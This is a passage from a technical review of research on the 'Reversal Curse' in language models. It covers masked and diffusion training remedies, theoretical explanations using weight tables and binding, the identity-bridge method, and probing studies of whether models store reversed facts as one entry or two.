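### Changing what the model predicts

Researchers can also change the training objective instead of the text. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Ang Lv and colleagues attributed the effect to next-token prediction. They adapted Llama's finetuning so that the model could use words on both sides of a gap. This raised accuracy at naming people from descriptions to 68%, according to Guo and colleagues, but hardly helped the model produce descriptions from names.

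Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, gave a more general account of why the objective matters. The probability of a text with two tokens, *x*₁ and *x*₂, can be split into factors in two ways:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = P(*x*₂) × P(*x*₁ | *x*₂)

The products P(*x*₁)P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) and P(*x*₂)P(*x*₁ | *x*₂) are equal by the rules of probability. But an autoregressive model learns only P(*x*₁) and P(*x*₂ | *x*₁), and nothing in its training makes its estimate of P(*x*₁ | *x*₂) consistent with them. A text of *D* tokens has *D* factorial (*D*!) possible prediction orders, and ordinary training uses one. A model has the "factorization curse" if it assigns the text a different probability when it predicts the tokens in another order. On this account, the Reversal Curse is one case of the factorization curse and has nothing specifically to do with logic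 or the meaning of "is".

According to the theory, reversing a text token by token fails for longer names because the model needs to predict the whole name, in its normal order, from what follows it. The theory also explains why masked training fails if it always hides the same share of tokens, such as 15%. Such training rarely hides a long name in full, so the model can often guess the missing part from the rest of the name.

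The remedy is to hide a random share of each text, anywhere from none of it to all of it. Over time, the model practices predicting every part of a text from every other part. Kitouni and colleagues tested this on artificial pairs of keys and values:

| Training | Forward direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with token-by-token reversals added | 100% | 0% |
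| Masked, fixed share | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, random share | 100% | 100% |

A model could pass this test by assuming that every relation works both ways, so the team added a test with chains of the form A → B → C. The model had to say what came before or after B, and a model that treats relations as symmetrical cannot tell A from C. Masking a random share of tokens again gave 100% accuracy in both directions. Reverse training that kept names whole gave the answer for the wrong direction 44% of the time, but adding markers around the reversed text fixed this. So a method that removes the reversal curse need not make a model wrongly infer "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob", an error that *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls over-reversal.

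The gains were smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and tested them on facts in both directions. Compared with next-token training, random masking raised reverse accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%.

This kind of training is also slow, because predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next token. On synthetic biographies, the model's accuracy at naming a person from a birth date reached 68%, but it was still improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

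### A diffusion model against GPT-4o

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used random masking at a much larger scale. They pretrained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps, masking some of its predictions again along the way.

The team collected 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. They gave each model one line and asked for the next line or the preceding one, with no finetuning for the task:

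| Model | Next line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's forward and reverse scores are 6.4 points apart, compared with 48.4 for GPT-4o. Most of the difference comes from LLaDA's forward score, which is 33.9 points below GPT-4o's, while its reverse score is only 8.1 points higher. Still, although LLaDA apparently learned these poems less well, it gives the preceding line correctly more often, as expected from training with random masking.

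The models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot show how much of this is due to the training objective. Qwen2.5, for example, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The result is also about reciting memorized lines and may not carry over to facts about people. Masking may not remove the effect completely, since *DiffER* (2026) proposes a remedy for the Reversal Curse in diffusion language models.

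## 2024 to 2026: explanations, and what the remedies change inside a model

By 2025, several training methods could get models to answer reversed questions. Their success did not explain why ordinary training fails, or show whether a model that answers in both directions stores one fact or two. Other studies investigated both questions, and their results bear on Nanda's 2023 suggestion that each direction needs its own look-up entry and Marcus's view, from the same year, that neural networks need new mechanisms.

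### A table of weights

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that fits Nanda's explanation. It analyzes a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with each name represented by a single token. This model effectively learns a table of weights, with a row for each name in a question and a column for each possible answer. A higher weight makes that answer more likely.

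Suppose that every weight starts at zero and the training data holds two facts: Alice's husband is Bob, and Carol's husband is Dan. Training then changes the table like this:

| Name in the question | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each 1 marks a weight that training has raised. In the proof, these weights keep growing, and the wrong answers in Alice's and Carol's rows sink slightly below zero. The rows for Bob and Dan stay at zero because the model never had to predict anything after those names. If someone asks for Bob's wife, all answers are equally likely. The theorem bounds the probability of the correct reverse answer at 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Training on other couples in both directions does not help, because those sentences change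 only the rows of the people they mention.

To test whether this also holds for deeper networks, the team trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The weights for the 60 missing reversals stayed close to zero, and the model did no better on them than random guessing.

The proof supports the look-up reading, but partly because it assumes that each name has its own row in the table. Real names often consist of several tokens, which they share with other names. The proof gives less support to Marcus's position. The table has room for the reverse facts, so the obstacle is the training procedure, not what the network can represent. A training rule that treated both orders alike would store those facts, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, it might also teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

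### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to fill the empty cells without any reversed facts. They added sentences that say nothing new, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". For one couple, the table now looks like this:

| Name in the question | Alice | Bob |
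|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | *x* | 1 |

No training sentence sets *x*, the weight from Bob to Alice. In the model of Zhu and colleagues it would not rise, because training can adjust each row separately. Ma and colleagues built the table as the product of two trainable matrices, closer to the way real transformers work, so the cells depend on one another. Gradient descent then tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm that still fits the training data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, and it is lower when the rows resemble each other. For this small table, with *x* between 0 and 1, it equals

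√(4 + (1 − *x*)²),

which falls from about 2.24 when *x* is 0 to 2 when *x* is 1. Filling the cell makes the two rows identical and the table simpler. Without the identity sentences, the only 1 is the forward weight from Alice to Bob. The norm is then 1 + *x*, which is smallest if the cell stays empty.

The theorem extends this to two or more couples and includes the words for the relations. It assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which shifts the answer from Bob to Alice. This may be a fair idealization of what pretraining teaches, but it means the model in the proof does not have to learn that the two relations are inverses.

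The method had to be changed to work on a real language model. The team finetuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, and the plain identity sentences failed completely. The model learned a shortcut instead, answering about 60% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". A roundabout version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six repetitions of each forward fact, raised reverse accuracy to about 50%, compared with zero after training on the forward facts alone. A similar test with parents and children gave about the same result.

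Accuracy fell sharply as the names got longer. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

None of the training sentences put Bob before Alice, so this is the kind of counterexample that the original team looked for and did not find. It is limited, though, because the sentences that worked use the word "wife" and give the right answer for every couple, leaving the model only to connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob". The result still shows that a reverse entry can arise without direct training, and that an ordinary transformer can partly overcome the reversal curse with ordinary next-token prediction. That counts against the strong form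 of Marcus's claim, although the result for three-token names suggests that the method works well only when a name behaves like a single symbol.

### One person, two representations

The length of names is also central to a rival account by Wang and Sun. They treat the Reversal Curse as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into one concept. They attribute the curse to two weaknesses of transformers.

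One explanation is that the model represents the same person inconsistently. When a name appears in a question, the network's lower layers combine its tokens into a representation of the person. When that person is the answer, the representation forms in the upper layers, as the model prepares to produce the name. Nothing in training links the two representations, so what the model learns about someone as an answer may not carry over to questions about them.

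The other is entanglement. Suppose *a* and *b* are the representations of two people with similar names, built from overlapping activations *α* and *β*. A training step of size *η* on the loss *L* then changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −*η*‖*α*‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − *η*(*α* · *β*) ∂*L*/∂*b*.

The first term is the correction for *a*. The second is the part of the correction for *b* that also applies to *a*, in proportion to the overlap.

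To test this, Wang and Sun first removed names and gave each entity a single learnable vector. They trained standard transformers on one set of entities with facts in both directions and a second set with facts in only one direction, then tested them on the missing reversals. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. These are each model's best test scores at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance. But when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

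This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose models failed with one token per name. However, their proof covers only a simplified layer, and their larger experiment had just 140 pairs in both directions, compared with thousands here. The amount of data may not fully explain the difference, because in a later experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, a standard model trained on nearly 40,000 short sequences with one token per entity still scored close to zero on reversals.

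### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Wang and Sun's remedy follows from their diagnosis. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun in which a model predicts representations instead of raw data. In their version, the lower layers turn a name into a vector, and the upper layers predict the vector of the answer. Training pushes the prediction toward the lower layers' vector for the correct entity and away from those of other entities. Each person therefore has the same representation whether they are the subject or the answer.

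With one lower and one upper layer, this model scored 0.86 on reversals. The score dropped as the network got deeper, to 0.23 with three lower and 18 upper layers. The team expected this drop if interference builds up from layer to layer. The score also dropped when more entities shared a first or last name. Making the layers wider helped only a little. Replacing part of the lower section with a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own vector, helped much more. But memory layers did not help standard transformers, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

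Wang and Sun claim to be the first to break the Reversal Curse without side-stepping it, which is true only in a narrow sense. Their design changes what the model predicts and requires the researchers to know in advance where each name's representation will form. The test also ranks known entities by similarity, and the model never has to write out a name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution relies heavily on "human scaffolding" and that the memory layer would be a hindrance if one person had two names.

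They posted the paper in April 2025. By September, Kim, Kim and colleagues had reported a similar result without a new model design, in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025). They trained ordinary transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the data included every relation. For the other half, it gave each person's sons and daughters but not their father and mother, and the models had to fill in the missing parents.

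All the models failed with weak weight decay. With stronger weight decay, some reached nearly perfect accuracy, while others trained with the same settings but different random seeds stayed below 40%. The names had several tokens, so standard transformers can sometimes handle such names, although they failed to in the binding experiments. Ma and colleagues describe their method as the first to work in autoregressive models without changing the training procedure or reversing the data, but Kim and colleagues had already done this with ordinary training. The family data did, however, include both directions for other people, and those models had no pretraining.

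The binding account partly supports Marcus, because it implies that networks lack something like a stable symbol for each person. The family experiment is evidence against him, because some of the models applied a rule much like his parent-and-child example to 500 families for which they had never seen it applied, though the experiment included only eight relations.

### When the answer is among the options

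Language models can sometimes use a reversed fact that they cannot recall. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six chat models on the original paper's invented celebrities, then asked both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. Scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appeared in the reply. The results for Llama-3 8B were typical:

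| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

After training with the name first, the model could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. After training with the description first, its multiple-choice score was little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions it could answer without options.

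Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias" toward names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the subject of that fact was a name at least 70% of the time. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Asked to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the work and chose Pendleton. Longer training did not remove the bias. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people to the training data improved only the answers about those people.

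The team presents the success on name-first facts as evidence that models understand that A and B are equivalent. A simpler reading, which fits their own explanation, is that a model given the names can look up what it knows about each one in the forward direction and pick the one that matches. It needs no reverse entry to do this. A model could also succeed by noticing which name and description occurred together in training, but the team answers that this would have worked equally well for description-first facts. The results therefore fit the look-up reading well. They also show that the Reversal Curse does less damage when a search engine or a list of candidates supplies the names.

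### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA do better on reversed questions, and the usual explanation is that they learn to fill gaps using words on both sides. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that this explanation is incomplete. From the sentence "A is B", a model may learn to predict A when B is to the right of the gap. A reversed question puts B to the left, and the training objective alone does not explain why learning one arrangement should help with the other.

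At least in a one-layer model, predicting A from B uses the same weight whether A comes before or after B. B contributes *αY* to the prediction, where *Y* is the weight from B to A and *α* is the attention from the hidden word's position to B. In many modern models, the positions of the words affect only *α*, so training on "A is B" with A hidden raises the same *Y* that the model uses to answer the reversed question. In the table for the two couples, this masked training directly fills the cell from Bob to Alice.

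The team checked this by training one-layer models on pairs in one order only. Masked diffusion models got between 34% and 56% of reversals right, depending on text length, while an autoregressive model got none. Reverse accuracy also depended heavily on the method of encoding position. On ten-token sequences, it was 11.5% when position also affected the stored content, 43.1% with the method that LLaDA uses, and 99.8% with a method that adds only a simple distance penalty to attention.

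In LLaDA itself, finetuning on forward facts steadily raised the probability of the reversed answer, but the forward answer remained more probable. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions about attention and does not explain how a model learns which relations are inverses. Even when the weight exists, a reversed question may fail to activate it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difference between a fact being available and being reachable. The result partly supports Marcus's argument, because details of the architecture clearly matter, and partly weakens it, because the details that help here have nothing to do with explicit symbols.

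### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models after masked training had worked. They used four benchmarks: short artificial sequences, comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), the original paper's invented celebrities, and a hierarchy of renamed animals and objects. Nearly all the artificial sequences appeared in both directions during training, compared with about half of the celebrity facts and 40% of the nonsense comparisons. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

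They compared two kinds of masked training. One used encoder-style models, which read a whole text at once and fill in hidden words. The other used decoder-only models, which read from left to right like ordinary chatbots. These received a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then had to produce the complete sentence. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on all four benchmarks. The team gives exact figures for masked training on three of them, along with the result when the model never had to predict A, the first item in the forward fact:

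| Benchmark | Encoder-style | Decoder-only | A never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The encoder and decoder figures are not a fair comparison of the methods, because on the last two benchmarks they come from different pretrained models, BERT-Large and Gemma 3. The last column is more important because it shows that the models did not learn to get from B to A by reading B while predicting other words. In a further test, an encoder-style model that never had to predict B could not complete even the forward sentence "A is B", although B had been visible throughout training.

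The models had learned more than an association between A and B. When given "glon are more dangerous than", which puts the words in the wrong roles, they never answered "femp".

The team then tested whether the two directions of a fact shared a representation. For 20 facts, they compared the models' internal activations at the point of answering. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the encoder-style model about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the difference between two activations whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. For the decoder-only model, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. For the encoder-style model, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject.

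Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that masked training probably adds a second entry for the reverse direction instead of creating one fact that works both ways. This is the most direct support so far for the look-up reading, and it suggests that Marcus's deeper complaint applies even when models score well on reversed questions. But the evidence is indirect. The two activations come from points where the model is about to produce different words, so some distance between them is expected even if they draw on a shared fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues also state that their probe detects only linear structure, so it does not rule out a systematic nonlinear link.

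The family experiment shows why this caveat matters. Kim and colleagues tested their models for a bilinear structure, in which the strength of a relation between a subject *s* and an object *o* is

*s*ᵀ*M**o*,

where *M* is a matrix for that relation. Transposing the matrix (swapping its rows and columns) gives the inverse relation, so the matrix for "husband" can also identify wives. In a model that had learned to reverse facts, this probe was more than 95% accurate in the middle layers, while in one that had not, it stayed near the one-third expected from guessing. Editing one fact in the successful model also changed its reverse correctly. A probe for a constant difference between subject and object, much like the pattern that Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for, performed near or below chance on average in the same model. At least some transformers can therefore store a relation once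 and use it in both directions, and a bilinear probe of the masked models would be a better test of whether they do so too.
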